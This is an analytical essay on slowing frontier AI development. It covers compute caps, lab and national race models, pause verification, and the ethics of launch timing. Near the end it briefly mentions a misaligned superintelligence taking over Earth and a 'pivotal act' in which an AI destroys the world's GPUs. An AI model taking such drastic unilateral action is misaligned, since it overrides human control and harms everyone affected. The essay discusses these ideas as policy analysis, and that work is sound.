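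Slowing the supply of chips is expensive. Companies' spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and most of the chips are used for purposes largely unrelated to frontier research. Limiting supply to slow a handful of laboratories would therefore also hurt hospitals and software companies. Factories that close or never open can't be replaced quickly if governments change their minds. The limit would also have to apply wherever chips are made and used, which would make any agreement between countries even harder to maintain.

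A government could instead let chips accumulate and lift the restriction slowly. Stein-Perlman recommends deciding in advance what comes after a limit on training runs, and favors raising the limit gradually or requiring safety tests for every large run over simply ending the limit. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to an eighth of a company's compute after a year-long pause would prevent any catching up and so preserve the full year of delay.

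A gradual ceiling has to stay in place long after the pause, however, and the temptation to remove it will persist. If compute quadruples during the pause and the ceiling then rises only as fast as compute does, companies will always have four times as much as they may use. If a court decision or a political panic removed the ceiling in the third year, it would allow the same fourfold jump as on the first day, but with more dangerous models. This remedy therefore depends on future governments keeping the ceiling in place. Heninger observes that temporary rules tend to last, which makes that somewhat more likely.

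Limits on research compute, such as the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose, act most directly on the source of recent progress. With Tadepalli's exponents, cutting research compute from the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example to 15 percent would slow software progress to about half its speed if labour stayed the same, or to about a quarter if nearly all the labour came from AI systems running on the restricted chips. Because the cap covers experiments, data generation and training, it slows the growth of algorithmic overhang as well as the use of new chips.

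Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer, because companies would otherwise relabel their capability research as safety research. Some useful safety projects would then have to compete for the 15 percent allotted to capability work.

A cap on a share also weakens as the total grows. If a company's compute doubles every six months, then after about a year 15 percent of its compute equals 64 percent of what it had when the cap began. The cap has then delayed the growth of research compute by about a year but not stopped it, which is in line with Larsen and Dean's own estimate of the delay. Gan points out that a company might even buy extra chips to regain its speed. Capping the amount of research compute rather than the share would prevent this. But the gap between what companies could do and what the law allowed would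 then widen every month, so the government would also need a plan for closing it slowly.

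## Checking how rival developers and countries respond

The total hazard is the sum of every developer's hazard, so a developer that slows down alone lowers only its own part. If three companies each create a hazard of 1 percent a month, the total is 3 percent a month. If one of them halves its hazard, the total falls by one sixth, to 2.5 percent.

The cut is smaller if the other two companies respond by hurrying. The total is 2.7 percent if their hazards each rise by a tenth, and a rise of a quarter brings it back to 3 percent, cancelling the cut. Customers can also undo part of the cut by moving to a rival. If the careful company halved its hazard by turning away risky customers, and half of that business goes to a rival where it is just as dangerous, the total is 2.75 percent.

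In the earlier base case, where the exit and hazard rates are equal, the chance that the exit comes first is 50 percent. It rises to 54.5 percent if one of three companies halves its hazard, and to 66.7 percent if all three do.

### Why three companies race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how fast companies would choose to develop AI. Each of three companies picks the share of its compute that goes to capability research and keeps that share for the whole takeoff, while safety research stays at 5 percent. One company wins the lead in the market, a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and companies that arrive earlier are more likely to win. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with a third if all three were level. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

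When the three companies race, each puts half its compute into capability research, which gives the familiar 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule instead set one share for all three to maximise their joint value, the share would fall to 0.06 percent, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. That joint value excludes the public's losses, so the companies would prefer the slower pace for their own sake, if each could rely on the others to keep to it.

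They race anyway because of the contest for leadership and because of the risk that each company imposes on the rest. A catastrophe would cost all three companies everything, but each weighs only its own loss. The model combines these forces in a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N - 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of receiving profits later, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With the model's inputs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. Under the common rule it is r, or 0.0025, because the companies count every loss and nobody gains a head start. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as it would under the common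 rule.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for leadership | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each company counts all the harm its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

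Neither force alone produces a race at 50 percent. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 percent, so the share of the danger that competition causes in the model depends on the order in which the forces are removed.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

If only one company adopted the 0.06 percent share and the others carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent, because one of three sources of hazard would nearly disappear. In the model, the others also slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, which lowers the chance to 57 percent. The total reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it applies to everyone.

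Rivals may not slow down when one company does. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of each company's value. If the prize were relatively smaller than the model assumes, a modest slowdown by one company would make the others speed up. A promise by all three companies to go slowly would not hold either, since each could gain by breaking it.

Requiring more safety research reduces the risk, but the companies' response offsets part of the benefit. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety and kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent under the model's equations. But safer development reduces the downside of speed, so the companies put all their remaining compute into capability research, which raises the chance to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the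 chance is 4.1 percent.

Adding competitors makes the race worse. The risk would be 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four. If companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so the race would end and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

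### How much depends on the inputs

The model assumes the length and risk of the full-speed takeoff. It also assumes that racing companies choose 50 percent and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice, so it can't show that competition is this strong. If the contest were half as strong, the companies would choose 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would choose 95 percent and the chance would be 81 percent.

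If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule would still lower the risk to about 4 percent, but the reduction would be 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, or the full-speed takeoff were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would explain the assumed pace. If safety research achieved nothing, even the common rule would not slow development.

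The common rule leaves much less risk than racing in every case the paper reports, but the size of the gap is a guess. Gan's other papers can't confirm that size because they share the same takeoff model and most of its inputs, so all the papers together count as a single line of evidence.

### What independent models find

According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the first formal model of developers who skimp on safety to win a race appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). The 2016 paper also found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can raise the danger.

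Developers in that model make one decision and can't revise it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two companies change speed at any time, from a full stop to full speed, while safety advances at its own fixed pace. There is no danger while capability stays at or below the level safety has reached. Once capability exceeds that level, the hazard grows with the gap between them. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

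Two equally advanced companies can pace themselves by waiting for safety to catch up, then advancing together only as fast as safety does. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when the companies race, and safety advances at 60 percent of full speed. Pacing lowers growth by 4 percentage points, to 6 percent, so both companies do better by pacing if racing carries an effective hazard above 4 percent a year. One of them might still gain by breaking away, so whether pacing lasts depends on how the other would respond.

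Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, both are stable, and what each company expects the other to do can decide the outcome. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

A voluntary promise may hold after all if companies can see a rival break away and can race in response, because that threat gives each a reason to hold back. Companies in Gan's model can't respond to a rival that speeds up, because they choose their research share only once. The threat works less well if companies hide their best models until release, since one can then build a lead before the others notice. Information about rivals therefore helps when companies can respond to it, but it does harm in the 2016 model, probably because developers there have no later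 chance to respond.

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states that must either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A pause can serve both states' interests if they consider losing control bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. Sometimes both would prefer a mutual pause but neither trusts the other. The leader may also pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. States that are nearly level are the most likely to race. The researchers conclude that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but is growing as fear of AI increases. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

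In both of these newer models, restraint becomes more likely when the players believe the danger is large, so credible evidence of risk could slow a race even before any rule does. Fear of a rival has the opposite effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### The White House accord

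On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have four layers of control:

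1. internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned
2. an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works
3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The one-page text sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and mentions later laws only vaguely. Basu reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

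*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from getting ahead. The audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. But even if they raised every company's safety share to 25 percent, the risk in the paper's model would still be the 53.6 percent described above. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, so it may miss benefits such as catching a dangerous AI system before release.

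Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests another way the accord could help. Outside evaluators who see a company's internal models could reveal whether it has broken away from the others. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. If evaluators reported how capable each company's best internal model is, mutual restraint would be easier to sustain, even without a speed limit. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its pace.

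The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on a pace of development, they could violate competition law. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not constrain the rival that American companies and officials mention most often.

### When the rival is another country

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a follower country six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so catching a leader that has stopped takes 12 months instead of six. The lead and the catch-up time follow AI Futures Project's estimates for the United States and China. Gan set the share of progress that comes from copying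 to fit those estimates, and nobody has measured it.

The leader can therefore pause for about a year without losing its lead, but it can't adopt the common rule that would suit its own companies best. At 0.06 percent research, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months.

The table shows the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the middle column, the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by using its AI for defence. In the last column, each country remains a danger until it finishes its own takeoff.

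| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader limits research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

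The risk cap lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent, but both raise the world's risk. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and its models are very capable and poorly protected. This is a reason not to save the delay for the end, at least while a rival is racing.

The last column shows a serious problem for any national pause, because a year of restraint by the leader barely changes the total if one country's success doesn't protect the other. The result is much better if the follower also becomes safer. The 94 percent falls to 62 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 percent if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A country that pauses should therefore share what it learns about safety, even with its rival.

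### Rivals who copy or steal

AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, in reply to the usual objection that China would win if America slowed down. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own. American companies can't yet keep out a determined state, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately. If they improved their security while they slowed down, the American lead at the most dangerous capability levels might even grow.

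Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese developers stay close behind American ones by distilling American models and exploiting gaps in export controls on chips. It argues that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race, companies would release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with these Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends.

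A longer lead lowers the risk only if the leader uses it for safety. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe after the longest possible pause falls from 29 to 18 percent. More than half of that improvement comes from the additional months, so a leader that used better security only to get further ahead would lose that part of it.

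### Why a pause agreement wears out

An agreement between the two countries could allow a much longer pause, but growing compute makes it harder to keep. The chips that build up an overhang also make cheating faster. Gan works through the problem as follows:

1. Both countries stop improving their models while their compute keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner. This takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.
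2. Inspectors have to find the programme within that time. If they find cheating at a rate of m per month and have w months, their chance of success is 1 - exp(-m × w).
3. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches 32 percent.
4. That requires m to be 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years.
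5. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, and inspection costs it 27 × m. Neither will therefore pay for an m above 0.056.

The required inspection becomes too expensive in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, even though the visible gap between the countries is the same as on the first day. Before then, inspection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

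Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Similar rivals have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the assumed inspection cost. Growing compute shortens the time, so in the model, a treaty that also froze both countries' chip stocks would stop this decline.

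A 36-month pause carries about a third less risk if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify it. A secret programme would still catch up just as quickly, but the agreement is worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more inspection. As a result, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

These dates depend on invented values for what each country wants and on lower risks than the rest of the model uses. They assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries comply and 40 percent if both race. Under the risks used elsewhere in the model, a race at the start carries an 80 percent risk, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research eventually lowers that risk enough to make the threat believable, but the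 agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the agreement is so little better than racing that it fails almost at once.

In the calculation, overtaking the frozen frontier also counts as a decisive win. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less from a secret programme, and the agreement is easier to keep.

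The five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A* is longer than any of these limits. To last, it would need inspections that get stricter each year, a cap on the chips a secret programme could use, or both.

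## Deciding what counts as a gain: years, living people or the long future

An agreement that holds for 18 months and then collapses may postpone a catastrophe without preventing it. Some people would call that a waste of effort, while others would call it 18 more months of life for eight billion people. The two groups might accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whether the agreement was worth making, because they value different things.

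### Years before a catastrophe

If nothing ever ends the risk of AI catastrophe, halving it from a constant 2 percent a year to a constant 1 percent leaves the chance of surviving forever at zero, but it doubles the average wait before a catastrophe from 50 years to 100.

Temporary measures add less. A pause that removes all hazard for a given number of years adds that many years. Halving the hazard for ten years adds about 4.8 years.

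Many of those years would come after everyone now alive had died anyway. If we count only living people and assume that they have 40 years left on average, the figure Bostrom uses, we can treat this as an ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent a year. A 2 percent yearly hazard then cuts life expectancy to 1/(0.025 + 0.02), or about 22 years. Halving the hazard raises it to about 29 years, and removing the hazard restores the full 40. Halving the hazard therefore gives each person about six more years, or some 50 billion years of life in total, even if catastrophe is certain in the end.

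### What a safer century is worth

Many of the people who worry most about extinction do so because the far future could contain vastly more people than are alive now. Even so, a simple model from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shows that a small cut in today's risk need not be enormously valuable. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to make this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward*.

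In Ord's model, every century that people survive has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 - r) + v(1 - r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 - r)/r. The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

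Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave every later century as it was.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 - r to 1 - r + fr, a gain of fr.
2. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself and v(1 - r)/r for the expected future after it. Together these come to v/r.
3. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r, which is fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, and removing it completely is worth only one century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

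A permanent cut does better. If the risk in every century falls to (1 - f)r, the value of the future rises from v/r - v to v/((1 - f)r) - v. The difference is

gain = (v/r) × f/(1 - f)

If the risk per century, r, is 20 percent, halving it permanently adds 5v, where v is the value of one century. That is ten times the 0.5v gained by halving it for one century only. A permanent 90 percent cut adds 45v, and the gain from a permanent cut grows without limit as f, the fraction of risk removed, approaches 1.

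A permanent cut in risk is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Halving the risk for good adds 50v if it starts at 2 percent a century, but only 5v if it starts at 20 percent. Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to treat small reductions in risk as overwhelmingly important.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and living better. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, halving this century's risk of 20 percent is worth 2.5v. If it rises with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 22.5v. With the same squared growth but a starting risk of 2 percent, halving the risk would be worth 2,475v, so growth in value strengthens the case for reducing risk far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists.

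### The time of perils

The arithmetic is very different if the danger is temporary, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds. Philosophers often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

The earlier example from *High risk, low reward* has two centuries at a 20 percent risk, then 0.1 percent in each century afterwards. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety from 64 to 72 percent. Since the safe future is worth 999v, that increase is worth about 80v, compared with 0.5v if the danger never ends. If the later risk were 1 percent a century, halving this century's risk would be worth only about 8v.

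As in the race between exit and catastrophe, a partial measure has great long-run value only if an exit is coming.

Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is true in the form pessimists need. They think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Some hope that political institutions will become more patient, for instance through citizens' assemblies that represent future generations. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that such reforms can help but doubts that voters would tolerate a government far more patient than they are.

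He is also sceptical about settling other planets. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably also reach Mars. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) shares the worry that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough, and suspects that long-run survival needs "a real game-changer".

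Thorstad thinks the economic argument, that richer societies will buy more safety, is among the best arguments that we live in a time of perils. He objects that an early version treated consumption as the source of danger, although pessimists mostly fear technology. He adds that countries have an incentive to leave safety spending to others, since each bears only part of the loss from a global catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids his criticism because technology itself raises the hazard in it. That answers the first objection but not the second, because the model still relies on an ideal planner.

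The hypothesis can matter even to someone who isn't confident in it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger ends after two centuries, as in the example, and a 90 percent chance that it never ends. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 8.5v on average, and nearly all of that value comes from the case where the danger ends.

### People alive today

Person-affecting ethical views count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom adopts such a view in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, although he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He had planned a second analysis from the standpoint of humanity's long-run survival, but set it aside.

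His starting point is that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that an aligned superintelligence would find ways to reverse ageing, so that everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. This is about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

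(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because the prize is 35 times as long as the life at stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom also considers waiting until the launch is safer, as an alternative to launching now or never launching. His result closely resembles Binder's rule for a single launch, with ordinary deaths replacing extinction from other causes. About 2.5 percent of the people who would have benefited die during each year of waiting. The table applies Bostrom's formula to different starting risks.

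| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

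Most of the waits are short because people keep dying in the meantime. As in Binder's model, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting prevents fewer expected deaths than it allows. If it is very fast, the launch is soon safe enough.

Other assumptions change the dates. With a 50 percent starting risk and a 10 percent yearly improvement, the wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait, since the old and the sick have the least time left. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would lengthen it. If people expected the treatment to cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than people now lose from a ten-year delay.

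The choice of whom to count matters more than any of these adjustments. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Suppose also that threats other than AI carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years, until the launch risk was just under 1 percent. Humanity would then have a 95 percent chance of surviving, compared with 81 percent after Bostrom's nine-year wait. But about 61 percent of the people alive at the start would have died of ordinary causes before the launch, compared with 21 percent under the shorter wait.

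### Objections to counting only the living

One reader's objection to the 97 percent threshold starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. The reader argues that almost everybody would find the certain launch monstrous, and that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the certain launch leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

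Bostrom replies that the threshold describes what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that his fuller models include more than the average. He adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answers that the later models can also favour launching at high risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, then by Bostrom's formula it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 32 percent.

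The comparison is a fair test of the moral view, and it shows that life expectancy alone can't justify a launch. But waiting until the risk is negligible would imply that ordinary deaths should count for nothing, which the comparison doesn't establish.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores most of what living people want. Many care about future generations and whether humanity survives. He predicts that if you asked people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, the usual answer would be below 1 percent. He also thinks that nobody should take this gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

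Häggström offers no survey to support his prediction, and the evidence on how much people care about extinction is mixed. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cites research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Bostrom argues that governments act much more as if they served present citizens than everyone who might ever live. Another commenter replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That reply seems right, and even a modest concern for the future would lengthen the waits in the table.

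Häggström also complains about how people will use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusion while encouraging readers to hurry. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also sums it up in a slogan in favour of moving quickly towards AGI.

### What economists would trade for growth and for safety

Economists usually compare risks of death with other goods by asking what people would give up to avoid them. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that his earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asked how large a one-off risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

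A calculation with the later paper's assumptions shows why mortality matters so much. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Spread over 40 remaining years, that makes each year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption. Extra consumption loses value quickly in the model, so becoming ten times as rich makes each year of life worth only a fifth more. People should accept a risk of at most 17 percent for that, and at most 18 percent even for unlimited wealth. Doubling the length of life, with no increase in wealth, would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

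Someone who expects AI mainly to bring faster growth therefore has reason to be cautious, while someone who expects it to cure ageing might accept a much larger risk. Both figures leave out future generations.

The 2025 paper is about how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming companies will build it anyway. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

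Jones then supposes that there is a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years ahead, that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. In this baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending to 29.5 percent of GDP. Across ten million simulations with different inputs and no weight on future people, the best spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, though it is zero in a third of them.

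These percentages look too high given the value the paper itself places on life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year units and the value of life in single years of consumption. With consistent units, the baseline would justify no spending, because spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person.

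The spending becomes worthwhile if the risk is higher. At a 5 percent risk, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, spending the same year of GDP would cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $125,000. Early spending may also achieve much more per dollar than he assumes, because people can start with the cheapest precautions. A large safety budget can therefore be justified without counting the far future, but at a 1 percent risk only if the money is more effective than in Jones's baseline.

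### How the standards rank the measures

The table below applies each standard to the same 2 percent yearly hazard. Where an exit is possible, it arrives at a rate of 2 percent a year. In the row with long lives, the exit is an aligned superintelligence that gives everyone still alive 1,400 years. The dollar figures are based on valuing the fall in risk over ten years at $10 million a life. They are rough because that valuation comes from people's choices about much smaller risks.

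Ending the danger ranks first by every standard, a lasting cut in the hazard second and a single safe year last. The standards differ most on a pause that also stops research. Such a pause adds a year before catastrophe and does nothing for the long future, but it lowers living people's life expectancy by about ten years if the exit would have brought them very long lives. People who expect such long lives also have more reason to speed up the exit. Doubling the exit rate would add about 224 years to their life expectancy, compared with 81 from halving the hazard. For the long future, the two changes are equally good.

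| What counts as a gain | One safe year, research continuing | One safe year, research stopped | Hazard halved for good | Danger ended now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years before catastrophe, no exit coming | 1 year | 1 year | 50 years | No limit |
| Life expectancy of living people, no exit coming | 5 months | 5 months | 6 years | 18 years |
| Life expectancy of living people, exit brings 1,400-year lives | 9 years | -10 years | 81 years | 954 years |
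| Chance of reaching a safe long future, exit possible | 1 point | 0 | 17 points | 50 points |
| Value per person at $10 million a life, no exit within ten years | $165,000 | $165,000 | $860,000 | $1.8 million |

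## Comparing partial measures with strategies that aim to end the danger outright

Ending the danger from AI would be better than reducing it, but a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence is much harder to bring about than a limit on research compute. The choice between them depends on how much each would achieve, how likely each is to happen, and whether work on the limit makes the treaty more or less likely.

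### The case for a complete halt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. On that view, a rule that makes developers slower or more careful would only delay extinction.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, draft a treaty to prevent this. They quote the book but don't rest their case on it, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues add that the nuclear industry, among others, takes strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less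 likely and would kill far fewer people. They grant that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it, including the regulators who would have to approve it under any milder rule.

Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, the coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have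 the necessary skills. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. If a country refused to stop, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues want every country included. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if those two countries made a deal without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

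The treaty's restrictions would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting them include a record of several years of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Like most partial measures, the treaty therefore relies on alignment research to end the danger, and its value depends on how long it lasts and whether that research continues under it.

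In the earlier base case, the hazard and the exit rate are both 2 percent a year, so the chance of survival is 50 percent. Suppose the treaty removes all the hazard while it lasts, research continues at its usual pace, and the treaty has a 4 percent chance of collapsing each year. The exit then comes before the collapse in 2/(2 + 4), or one third, of cases. In the other two thirds, the hazard returns and the chance of survival is 50 percent again. The total chance of survival is 67 percent, the same as from permanently halving the hazard. If the treaty lasts 50 years on average instead of 25, the total rises to 75 percent. The full gain of 50 points requires a treaty that is certain to last until the exit.

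### One decisive act

An older version of the all-or-nothing strategy doesn't need governments to agree. A team that has built an aligned AI uses it to shut down every other project, by force if necessary, which supporters call a pivotal act. Yudkowsky usually illustrates this with an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

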